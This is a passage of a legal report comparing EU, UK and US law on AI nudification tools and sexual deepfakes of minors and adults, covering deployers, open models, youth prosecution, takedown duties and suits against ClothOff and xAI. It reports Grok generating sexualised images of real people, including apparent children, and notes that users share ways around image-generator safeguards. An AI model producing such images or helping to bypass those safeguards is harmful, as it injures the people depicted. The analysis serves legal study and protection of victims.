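The European Union has passed something close to that narrower ban. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act, its 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that make CSAM or make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator breaks the ban only if it lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers added the ban after Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. The ban is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which mostly simplifies or delays other parts of the Act.

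### What providers may not supply

The ban is in Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden practices. It applies mainly to a "provider", meaning a person or company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges for it.

One prohibition covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. Another prohibition covers CSAM as defined in EU criminal law, regardless of consent. That definition, like Spain's code, includes realistic images of a child's sexual organs. A fake of a topless 15-year-old might fall outside the CSAM definition, but the prohibition on intimate images would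 still cover it.

The EU ban is narrower than Minnesota's on most of the points xAI attacked. It leaves out swimwear, bare-chested men and consenting adults, and it exempts companies that take reasonable precautions. The drawback is that it would not cover bikini videos like those in Radnor.

A nudification site breaks the ban because making such images is its intended purpose. A site for consenting adults could in theory stay legal, but under the recital, it should have a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a service that requires only an email address to sign up. The operator of such a service cannot know whether the girl in the photo agreed or how old the customer is.

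A general image generator is in breach if all of the following are true:

- prohibited images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design, training or features;
- users can get them without significant technical modification;
- it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

The word "reproducible" should protect a company from liability for one image that nobody can produce again. It is less clear how good the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the images, while the recital accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A recital cannot override an article, but the recital's standard will probably prevail, because the article also requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures and no filter is perfect. While lawmakers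 were negotiating, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) likewise argued in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the rights group AlgorithmWatch, against banning systems whose safeguards users can bypass only with considerable effort.

If a company's filters stop 9,990 of 10,000 attempts, the ten failures could be ten violations in Minnesota, while in the EU they would be evidence about whether the safeguards were good enough, and the company could respond with its test results. The EU standard will also rise, since a filter that was state of the art in 2026 may be inadequate in 2028.

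### Why a teenager at home falls outside the ban

Article 5 also prohibits a "deployer" from using an AI system for the purpose of making these images. Generating a nude by accident is not a breach, and neither is using a badly protected tool lawfully. A deployer who deliberately makes a fake nude is in breach even if the tool is lawful.

The definition of deployer excludes a 15-year-old who fakes a nude of a classmate, though he would be in breach on the ban's wording alone. It covers people and organisations using an AI system under their authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* still contains that exception. The 2026 regulation added other definitions to the article but did not change this one or Article 2(10), which exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal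 and non-professional.

The boy therefore answers under national criminal law and, if he shares the picture, perhaps under the GDPR. A regulator could object that spreading fakes through a school is not purely personal. One of the Almendralejo boys in Spain was fined under the GDPR despite its similar exemption for personal and household activity. In Lindqvist (2003), the EU's highest court had held, under an earlier privacy law, that publishing personal data on the open internet goes beyond such activity. The objection is weaker under the AI Act, because the Act regulates the use of the tool, which ends before the boy shares anything. A teenager who sold fakes to classmates would be more likely to fall under the Act, since a regular income starts to look professional.

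A school that gives pupils an image tool is probably a deployer, but it would not breach the ban if a pupil misused the tool, because making fake nudes was never the school's purpose.

Leaving teenagers out is sensible. The Act is a product law with fines designed for companies, and juvenile courts and child protection services are better equipped to deal with a 14-year-old. But the outcome then varies by country, and in Spain a 13-year-old has no criminal responsibility. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing certain sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but it does not set a common age of criminal responsibility.

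### Fines and enforcing bodies

The fine for a breach can reach €35 million or, for a business, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, while a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. This is odd because the ban is aimed at nudification sites, many of which are small. If authorities could enforce it, an order to leave the market would hurt such a business more than a fine.

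Enforcement is split between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office has sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok appears to qualify on both grounds. An app that runs on another company's model normally falls to a national authority. Under the regulation, the AI Office oversees the generators that Google and Meta build on their own models, although NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026) predicts that Ireland's own AI office, then five months old, will be at the forefront of enforcement because both companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

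The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems and impose daily penalties until the company complies. If a national authority asks the office to act, it must say within four months whether it will. Victims can complain to the competent authority, and the Commission says people can also enforce the ban directly in court. The office's fines go into the EU budget, so a victim who wants compensation still depends on national law.

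The first day showed how hard enforcement will be. On the afternoon of December 2, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported by NewsIreland.EU. The ten sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. The one site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. A single afternoon is far too short a test, and Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, commissioned the research. Still, operators that European authorities can easily act against may well be the first to leave.

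Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act applies to providers outside the EU. But collecting a fine from an anonymous operator abroad will be as hard for a European authority as for Minnesota.

Companies that lead customers to the tools are easier to find. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked what they do to keep nudification apps from spreading and to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. These are requests for information, not yet accusations. They may matter more than the ban in school cases, since most of the image makers in Thorn's small sample had used an app store.

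### What safeguards can and cannot do

The recital gives examples of safeguards at different stages, from cleaning training data to acting on reports of misuse. Some depend on the developer running the model on its own servers.

| Safeguard | What it does | Main weakness | If anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Removes sexual images before the model learns from them | The model may still combine things it learned from other pictures | Remains in the model, but further training can undo it |
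| Refusing requests | The model declines, or separate software blocks the request first | Misses some harmful requests | Trained refusals can be undone; separate software depends on whoever runs the model |
| Checking outputs | Software examines the picture before the user sees it | Misses some fakes and blocks some lawful pictures | Depends on whoever runs the model |
| Marking provenance | Adds a machine-readable sign that AI made the picture | Prevents nothing, and the mark can get lost | Depends partly on whoever runs the model |
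| Acting on reports | The provider closes accounts and fixes failures | Comes after the harm | The developer has no accounts to close and can only improve the next version |

Output checks that catch more fake nudes also block more lawful pictures. Suppose a generator makes a million pictures a day, of which 1,000 are fake nudes. A checker that catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would let ten fakes through and stop 9,990 lawful pictures. Making the checker stricter would reduce the harm to girls but block more medical drawings and beach photos. The words "reasonable and adequate" leave regulators to decide how strict the checks must be.

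Article 50 of the Act separately requires provenance marking. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). An accompanying code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking, so that one may survive if another is lost. A mark could help a girl prove that a picture is fake and, if it identified the generator, work out whom to sue.

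Tests of popular tools suggest that many providers have hardly tried to add safeguards. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how the European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and only 3% of tools, evidently from a larger sample, had any moderation. Nine tools are a small sample, and the result shows how often safeguards are missing rather than how often good ones fail. But a tool that produces a fake nude on a plain request does so foreseeably and reproducibly, so its provider would have little defence before a regulator.

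The evidence on stronger safeguards is more mixed. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann write that most large general systems already try to block such images, but that users share ways to get around the blocks in online forums. The two do not report how often the blocks fail. xAI's restrictions on Grok in Minnesota suggest that how well a company's safeguards work also depends on how much lawful use it is willing to give up.

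Regulators will need independent tests, but testing whether a system will make sexual images of minors can itself be a crime. The regulation exempts uses that national law treats as legitimate, including attempts to get around a system's safeguards to check that it complies. In a country whose law has no such defence, law-abiding providers may be unable to test the safeguard that matters most to schools.

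### Open models after release

Developers of open models lose most of their control on release, because people then run the models on their own computers. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 5. Under the recital, however, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. The recital suggests monitoring for misuse only to providers that keep effective control, such as through a website. A developer of open weights must therefore put most of its safeguards in place before release, by filtering the data, training the model to refuse prohibited requests and testing the result.

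If the model produces fake nudes only after someone else has retrained it, the original developer is probably not in breach, because of the exception for significant technical modification. But the regulation does not define "significant". Retraining a model takes some skill, while installing an add-on that a stranger has already trained may take very little. If "significant" refers to how hard the final user has to work, developers would have to anticipate easily available add-ons. If it refers to how much the add-on changes the model, developers could mostly ignore such add-ons. The first reading protects girls better, but it makes developers responsible for add-ons they did not build and may not know about.

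A developer that publishes only model weights could also argue that the ban does not cover it, because Article 5 applies to AI "systems" and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds parts such as a user interface. The recital mentions open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exempt them all, but it does not settle whether weights alone count as a system. A company that builds an app around the weights is clearly a provider.

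Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted whoever removes a model's safeguards to be liable, not the original provider. That is fair, since the person who removes them chooses the result. It also fits the Act's definition of a provider, at least for a business. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model might fall outside that definition, because the Act defines placing a system on the market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the product is free.

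The websites that host altered models are in a better position to act, but it is not clear that a host counts as the provider of tools other people made. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models and to require hosts, app stores and payment firms to check whom they serve. They also want the rules to cover "gateway" sites, which link to a nudification tool beside a named person's photo or biography. In their audit of the 720 members of the European Parliament, they found 22 on gateway sites and eight, all women, in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Politicians are easier to search for than schoolgirls, so these figures are weak evidence about pupils, but the case for a duty on hosts does not depend on them.

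The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 do not cover the new prohibitions, as Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes. The Commission published draft guidelines for them on December 2 and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. The final version should at least explain whether a ready-made add-on counts as a significant modification.

No guideline can retrieve the image generators that people have already downloaded. The ban does not cover a boy who runs one at home for his own use or an adult who merely keeps one on a computer. The United Kingdom has gone further by making it a crime to possess certain image generators.

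## The United Kingdom's offences for makers, suppliers and holders of image generators

The possession offence is in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026, but the offence does not yet seem to be in force. Part 5 of the Act deals separately with two kinds of tool. Section 72 concerns tools for making child abuse images and applies even to people who only possess one. Section 99 concerns nudification tools and applies only to people who make, adapt or supply them. Whether a 15-year-old could be liable for having such an app on his phone therefore depends on which section covers it.

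### Tools made for child abuse images

Under section 72, it is an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover model weights as well as finished apps. The images include realistic fakes of anyone under 18. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

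Whether the offence covers a model depends on the words "made or adapted for use". A model trained on abuse images, or trained to reproduce a particular child's likeness, clearly qualifies if its purpose is to make abuse images. The government had these models in mind. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) describes a web page linking to models that reproduced 128 named victims of abuse. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose ordinary models other people misuse.

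An app that undresses whoever is in the photo is a harder case. A prosecutor could argue that its maker built it for pictures of 15-year-olds as much as adults, and the argument would be strong if the advertisements showed schoolgirls. Section 72 does not require abuse images to be the tool's only purpose, or even its main one. The defence would point to the narrower description in the government's factsheet, but judges interpret the words of an Act and give a factsheet little weight.

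English law has used almost the same phrase for offensive weapons since 1953. It covers a cosh, which is made for causing injury, but not a kitchen knife, which merely can injure. The weapons law also covers ordinary objects that the holder intends to use as weapons, but section 72 has no equivalent. So a boy who keeps an ordinary photo editor on his phone does not commit the possession offence, even if he plans to use it to make a fake sexual image of a classmate.

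Anyone who relies on a defence has to prove it. A holder is not guilty if someone sent him the tool unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. That should protect most pupils in a group chat where somebody posts such a tool. A holder or supplier also has a defence if he did not know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect it. Neither defence is available to a person who made or adapted the tool. Further defences cover crime prevention and criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

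Internet companies do not commit the offence by merely transmitting a user's data. A company that hosts the tool is not liable if it did not know what the user had uploaded and removes it promptly on finding out. A website that hosts thousands of AI models can therefore wait for complaints but cannot ignore them. If a company does commit the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is guilty too. A director who never asked what the company was selling is probably not liable, because carelessness does not amount to consent or connivance.

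Section 72 was not yet in force in late August 2026, and ministers do not appear to have announced a start date. Only some of the Act took effect on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Powell reports in *MOJ circular* that ministers have since brought the Act's pornography offences into force.

### Nudification tools

Section 99, in force since June 29, 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for creating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: overarching factsheet* (2026) lists the same four acts. The section does not make it an offence to possess such a tool.

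The prosecutor must show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the maker produced or supplied the tool for this use, but does not have to prove what the maker intended. A site that advertises naked pictures of "anyone" would probably meet this test even if it calls itself an art project.

The maker has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images of someone without consent. This is much closer to the European Union's approach than to Minnesota's. The maker of a general image generator may never need the defence, because a reasonable person might not think a tool for drawing posters and retouching photos was "for" fake nudes. That is less clear if the company knows that customers use the tool for little besides fake nudes, or promotes the feature they use to make them.

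Section 99 takes its definition of a fake intimate image from an earlier offence of creating one of an adult, so the image must appear to show an adult. A tool that produced only images of children would therefore fall outside section 99 and come under section 72, which is not yet in force. This gap matters little in practice because the apps in school cases produce fake nudes of adults as readily as of teenagers.

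App stores may be the most interesting targets. Internet services have the same protection as under section 72, but only until they know what they are hosting. A store that reviews each app before listing it will find it harder to claim it didn't know than a site where uploads appear automatically. A letter like the one San Francisco's City Attorney sent to Apple and Google would make that claim even harder. British nationals and companies can also commit the offence abroad.

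Police have had Home Office guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), since October 15. The Act also lets the technology secretary bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates internet services, and require them to reduce the risk of illegal AI content. If ministers use that power, a company that runs a generator inside a chatbot would be subject to a regulator as well as the criminal law.

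### Authorised testing of AI models

To find out whether its model can make abuse images, a company has to try to make some, which is normally a crime in Britain whatever the motive. Section 111 lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. These testers could check whether someone built or altered a model to produce illegal images, or whether an ordinary model can be made to produce them.

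The regulations may set conditions and fees for an authorisation and make it a crime to breach the conditions. The defence can extend to making and possessing abuse images, possessing the tools section 72 covers, and creating fake intimate images of adults. Ministers have had the power to make the regulations since June 29, but a tester can't use the defence without both regulations and an authorisation.

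This is better than leaving companies to guess whether they would be prosecuted, and it would give a maker some evidence that it had taken all reasonable steps. But section 111 does not require anyone to test. Careful companies will apply for authorisation, though nudification sites will not. Parliament would have to require tests before release to reach the companies in between.

### What the law means for a 15-year-old

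Most of what a young user might do was already illegal. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers making, showing and distributing an indecent photograph of anyone under 18, and since 1994 it has also covered computer-made images that look like photographs. "Indecent" is a lower standard than the American "lascivious", so a fake image that shows only nudity will usually meet it.

| What the 15-year-old does | Possible offence | Maximum for an adult | In force |
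|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an ordinary nudification app without using it | None under section 99; section 72 if the maker built or adapted the app for child abuse images | 5 years under section 72 | Section 72 apparently not |
| Sends the app to a friend | Supplying a nudification tool | 3 years | Yes |
| Adapts a model to make sexual images of a classmate | Making or adapting an abuse-image generator | 5 years | Apparently not |
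| Makes a fake nude of a classmate under 18 | Making an indecent image of a child | 10 years | Yes |
| Keeps the picture | Possessing it | 5 years | Yes |
| Shows it to someone or posts it | Showing or distributing it | 10 years | Yes |
| Makes a fake nude of a teacher | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult | A magistrates' court sentence | Yes |

A 15-year-old would normally go to a youth court, which cannot impose more than two years in custody. The last offence in the table took effect on February 6, 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* that only magistrates' courts can try it, though a youth court would hear a 15-year-old's case. A pupil who makes a fake sexual image of his teacher therefore faces a much lighter charge than one who makes a fake sexual image of a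 classmate.

At present, a boy commits no offence under these two sections merely by having a nudification app. He commits one when he makes the picture, even if he deletes it before anyone sees it. Under the American Take It Down Act, by contrast, he commits no offence until he publishes it. If section 72 comes into force and a court reads it broadly, the app itself could become evidence of a crime before he has used it on anyone's photo.

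That would be hard on curious teenagers. It would also be arbitrary, because liability could depend on whether a boy downloaded an app or used a website. He possesses a program he has downloaded, but it is hard to see how anyone possesses a service on a company's server. Parliament aimed the possession offence at people who collect models built for abuse. Before the offence takes effect, prosecutors should say that they will not use it against a minor who has only an ordinary nudification app.

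A boy who sends one of these image generators to a friend supplies it, and sending a link may count as offering to supply it. Recommending a tool does real damage, but few 15-year-olds will suspect that a link could expose them to a charge meant for companies.

Two further provisions, neither of which exempts minors, could apply to young users once ministers bring them into force. One extends a ban on guides to abusing children to cover advice on making abuse images, which might include tips saved from a chat. The other, section 77, makes it a crime to run or moderate an online space intending to help people abuse children, including by sharing abuse images. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 77 could also cover a private room that two pupils set up to exchange fakes, as the Lancaster boys did on Discord, although legislators had the administrators of abuse sites in mind.

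### Outcome 21 and decisions not to prosecute

Such broad offences are workable in England and Wales only because police and prosecutors decline to use them against most children. The 1978 Act covers a girl of 15 who takes an indecent photograph of herself, as child pornography laws did in the American sexting cases. Since January 2016 the police have had a formal way to close such a case.

Police must give each recorded crime an outcome code. They use Outcome 21 when further investigation might produce enough evidence to act against a suspect, but they have decided that investigating further would not be in the public interest. The child receives no conviction or caution and does not have to admit anything, but the police still record a crime with the child as the suspect.

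In 2016 the College of Policing, the professional body for officers, issued guidance that recommends outcome 21 when young people have shared images without abuse. Officers should check for exploitation, grooming, a profit motive, malice or persistent behaviour, and should not use the code if they find any. A boy who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate and posts it to humiliate her would be ineligible because he acted with malice. The guidance is harder to apply to a boy who made a single image out of curiosity and deleted it, since the girl never consented but he may have meant her no harm, though the wording of outcome 21 would let an officer close his case.

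Outcome 22 looks more suitable for him. Police use it when a child has completed educational or other preventive work and further action would not be in the public interest. The boy still avoids a conviction, and the girl at least learns that he had to do something. For more serious cases, police can give a youth caution, with or without conditions, if he admits the offence.

A charge under the 1978 Act requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which any Crown prosecutor may give on the director's behalf. The prosecutor first asks whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The younger the suspect, the less likely prosecutors are to think a prosecution necessary. They also weigh the harm to the victim, the seriousness of the offence and the effect of a prosecution on the child's future. Under the prosecution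 service's guidance on consensual images, charging two children of similar age in a relationship is not usually in the public interest, but bullying, exploitation or grooming may justify a charge. Sharing a fake sexual image in a class chat is much closer to bullying than to a consensual exchange.

Section 72 does not require the director's consent, although Parliament included that safeguard for several new pornography offences in the same Part of the Act. Prosecutors would probably review a charge against a minor anyway. A guaranteed review would still be sensible for an offence that a teenager could commit by failing to delete an app.

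Pennsylvania's prosecutors had no published criteria like these. The British criteria leave plenty of room for disagreement, since two officers can differ over whether the same picture is a joke or malicious. But a parent can at least ask which factor decided the case.

### Criminal record checks and the available numbers

An outcome 21 record does not appear on a basic or standard criminal record check. An enhanced check, which employers use for work with children, can include it years later if a chief officer reasonably believes it to be relevant and thinks it ought to be disclosed. Disclosure of one consensual picture from the age of 14 should be rare, but the police cannot promise that it will never happen. The applicant can ask an independent reviewer to look at the decision.

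Youth cautions have not appeared automatically on any check since November 2020, though police still have the same discretion to disclose them. A conviction for making an indecent image of a child appears on standard and enhanced checks for life, whatever the offender's age at the time. This difference is a strong reason to prefer a caution for a boy who admits making a single fake and seems unlikely to do it again.

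Registration as a sex offender is much less of a threat than in many American states. Someone under 18 who makes an indecent image has to register only if a court sentences them to at least 12 months in custody. Sections 72 and 99 set the same threshold for their own offences, for adults as well as minors.

Figures on how police use these powers are poor. In 2019 about 27 of the 43 forces told the Guardian, a British newspaper, that they had investigated roughly 6,500 sexting cases with suspects under 14 since the start of 2017. Only a few dozen, well under 1%, had led to a charge, caution or summons, whereas 36% of the American cases in which one minor had wronged another led to an arrest. The comparison is unfair to the American police, because the British children were younger, some were below the minimum age of ten, and many had only sent pictures of themselves. The British figures also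 predate nudification apps, so they don't show how police treat boys who make fake nude images of classmates.

Newer data cover victims instead. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, says in *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* that hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said someone had faked or manipulated them. Some of those images will have come from classmates and some from adult extortionists. The police could fill the gap by publishing outcomes for suspects under 18, with AI images as a separate category.

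### When school staff must tell the police

Sections 85 to 95 will require adults who work with children in England to report suspected child sexual offences to the police or the local authority. Ministers had not brought this duty into force by late August 2026 either.

Parliament avoided the main weakness of Pennsylvania's new reporting law. A teacher in England need not report a sexual picture that teenagers aged 13 or over took and shared consensually if she is satisfied that a report would be inappropriate. A fake does not qualify for this exception, because the girl it depicts did not consent. If the girl or a friend tells a teacher about the fake, and a reasonable teacher would suspect an offence, the teacher must report it even if the accused boy denies it.

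Under a separate exception, a counsellor who learns of the fake only from the boy's own confession has no duty to report it if the counsellor reasonably believes that everyone involved is a child and that the girl is at least 13. This could encourage boys to ask for help before a picture spreads. It could also leave the girl unaware of the picture for months, and a good counsellor would often report it anyway.

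Failing to report is not a crime, but it can count towards barring someone from work with children. Deliberately stopping a colleague from reporting is a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. A head teacher who orders a teacher to keep quiet to protect the boys' futures would risk prosecution.

### Removal within 48 hours

Section 100 adds a takedown duty to the Online Safety Act, which has applied since June 29. The girl or someone acting for her reports the image, declares in good faith that it is an intimate image of her, gives enough detail to find it and leaves contact details. The platform must have proportionate systems designed to remove the reported image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at most, the same limit as in American law.

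Parliament settled several points that Congress left open. The removal duty covers fakes because it refers to an existing offence that includes images which "appear" to show someone in an intimate state. Platforms must also remove content they identify as "the same, or substantially the same", which should include a copy with a caption added. Search engines have a parallel duty, so if a foreign site ignores a girl's request to remove her picture, her classmates will still find it harder to look up.

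The British duty is weaker in one respect. The platform has to run a proportionate system, so one late removal is not necessarily a breach. The platform also makes the first decision on a report, and it may refuse to remove the image if it considers that the image is not intimate, that it was shared with consent, or that the person reporting it has no connection to it. The girl can then complain through a fast-track procedure.

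Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) highlights personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply. Before that liability can arise, Ofcom must investigate, find a breach and order the company to do something specific about intimate images. The company commits the new offence only if it disobeys the order without a reasonable excuse, and managers who consented to the disobedience can also be guilty. A manager therefore cannot be imprisoned just because an image stayed up for a few days. The threat of prosecution should matter most to a company that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of business. Ofcom can already fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

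Ministers must also designate a registry that gives internet companies information about non-consensual intimate images, and they may later require companies to share hashes with it. In the United States the FTC can only recommend this. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), new laws will also make platforms remove predators as soon as they share CSAM. A fake sexual image of a 15-year-old is also CSAM, so a pupil who posts one could lose his account.

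More laws may follow. On December 2 the government asked for evidence on whether to act against other forms of degrading behaviour online, in the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026).

The girl gets no compensation directly from any of these offences or duties. Section 96, in force since June 29, may help her sue. It abolishes the time limit on certain injury claims by people who suffered sexual abuse as children, unless a fair hearing has become impossible. The section does not define sexual abuse, so a company could argue that a faked picture does not count. If the girl wins that argument, she could sue at 30 over a picture a boy made when she was 14, but she would still have to show an injury, such as a psychiatric one, and find a defendant who owed her a duty of care.

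## Lawsuits against ClothOff and xAI, and xAI's suit against a user

A New Jersey girl sued a classmate she accuses of making a fake nude of her, and later sued the company behind the tool she says he used. She was 14 in 2023, when she says he put a beach photo from her Instagram account through ClothOff, one of the tools boys used in Almendralejo. Her suits allow a rare comparison between what a victim can get from a young user and from a tool maker.

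### The suit against the classmate

The girl sued the boy in federal court in February 2024, a month after learning that he would not face charges. According to her complaint, he was not charged because the police could not use the information the school had gathered, and possible witnesses would not talk to them or hand over their devices (Moen, 2024, *Student Files Federal Suit After AI Image Manipulation*).

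She asked for $150,000 for each time the boy had shared the pictures, plus legal fees. Besides ordinary injury claims, she relied on two federal statutes, according to Connell Foley's *Karen Randall Quoted in NJLJ Story Concerning "Deepfake" Porn* (2024). One is Masha's Law, which the Lancaster families also used in their claims for a fixed $150,000. The other, from 2022, lets people sue when their intimate images are disclosed without their consent.

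Both laws have weaknesses in a case like hers. Masha's Law requires a child pornography offence, and a picture that shows only nudity may not qualify. The 2022 statute does not mention fakes, so the boy could argue that the naked body is not hers. It is also doubtful that she could multiply the sum by the number of times he shared the pictures. In Prewett v. Weems (2014), the Sixth Circuit held that Masha's Law gives each victim one minimum award, however many violations there were. If the boy had sent the pictures ten times, that rule would cut the claim from $1.5 million to $150,000, though the ruling does not bind courts in New Jersey.

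Within two weeks of the girl's filing, a judge temporarily barred the boy from viewing or sharing the pictures and from deleting anything on his phone or computer. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that she had mainly wanted to find out what had happened and which images were involved. That was harder because she was suing under child pornography law, and people invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. She could recover the most money under that law, but it also gives the boy a good reason to say nothing. A civil jury may hold a defendant's silence against him, but she still would not learn who has copies.

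Nobody seems to have reported an outcome, and Vogt said that confidentiality rules limited what he could discuss.

### The suit against ClothOff

In October 2025, when she was 17, the girl sued ClothOff's operator, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. She also named two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, who she says developed and run the service. She mainly alleges that ClothOff offers to undress nearly anyone without the safeguards needed to prevent CSAM, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025). A Yale Law School clinic is working on the case with Vogt, who thinks existing law, including product liability, is enough to win it.

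ClothOff has said that using its service to make CSAM is "technically impossible", and has compared the criticism to the early reaction to Photoshop. The denial is hard to reconcile with the Almendralejo case, where the girls in the pictures were as young as 11. The Photoshop comparison fails because, according to New Jersey 101.5, ClothOff has marketed itself as a way to "undress anyone".

Getting the defendants into court is harder. The girl's lawyers must formally deliver the legal papers, usually through a government office in the defendant's country. If that fails, they can ask the judge to allow another method, such as email. They must also show that ClothOff did enough business with Americans for a New Jersey court to hear the case. If the operator still doesn't respond, the judge can rule against it by default. To collect, the girl would have to find its money in a country whose courts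 enforce American judgments, and Belarus is unlikely to be one. New Jersey 101.5 described the case as still under way in 2026, and there appear to be no later reports of delivery, a default or a judgment.

| | Classmate | ClothOff's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Money sought | $150,000 for each time he shared the pictures | Damages |
| Court orders sought or won | Temporary order not to view or share the pictures, or destroy evidence | Deletion of her pictures, no use of them for training, removal of the service |
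| Main obstacle to evidence | Right to silence | Defendants may never appear |
| Main obstacle to payment | A teenager has little money | Assets abroad, if anyone can find them |

Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images* describes requests about deletion and training, which may be worth more than damages. No order against the boy can stop ClothOff from serving his friends. Even a default judgment against ClothOff could help, because American firms that supply the site's web address or process its payments would have a reason to stop. The girl also alleges that several other nudification tools run on ClothOff's system. If she could prove this, one order might disrupt several services. But the benefit would go mostly to other girls, and she might spend years on the case without recovering the cost of her therapy.

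### The Grok episode

xAI, by contrast, has an American address and plenty of money. It became part of Elon Musk's SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, though its lawyers still sue as xAI.

Paying subscribers to the social network X could use Grok there from December 2024, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). They could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit an image, and it would publish the result in reply. A single request therefore both made and shared the image, whereas a boy using an ordinary nudification app makes a picture and then decides whether to share it. A year later, X opened image generation to all its users, and many began asking for sexualised versions of strangers' photos. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) recounts that Musk joined in by having Grok put him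 in a bikini and replying "perfect".

The image counts that Minnesota cites in court come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that about 23,000 of Grok's sexualised images appeared to show children. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. Both statements could be true, because a sexualised image can show someone in a bikini, and an estimate based on apparent age will include some adults. But Musk denied only nudity, which did not answer the complaint that Grok was sexualising children.

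X restricted the feature on January 8, 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, and Apple privately threatened to remove it from the App Store, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). When the American broadcaster NPR tested chatbots in July, Google's and OpenAI's refused to put a woman in a bikini, and the free version of Grok returned an error. So companies could block at least the most obvious requests once they chose to.

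### The class actions in California

xAI faces several proposed class actions in California's federal courts. A woman who had posted a clothed photo of herself and found an altered version on X the next day filed one of them on January 23. Her complaint, as Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* summarises it, is that xAI did not filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data as its competitors do. The suit now has four plaintiffs, including one man and one person who says a user altered pictures of her as a minor. xAI wanted the judge to pause it or move it to Texas, relying on X's terms of service. In September he refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

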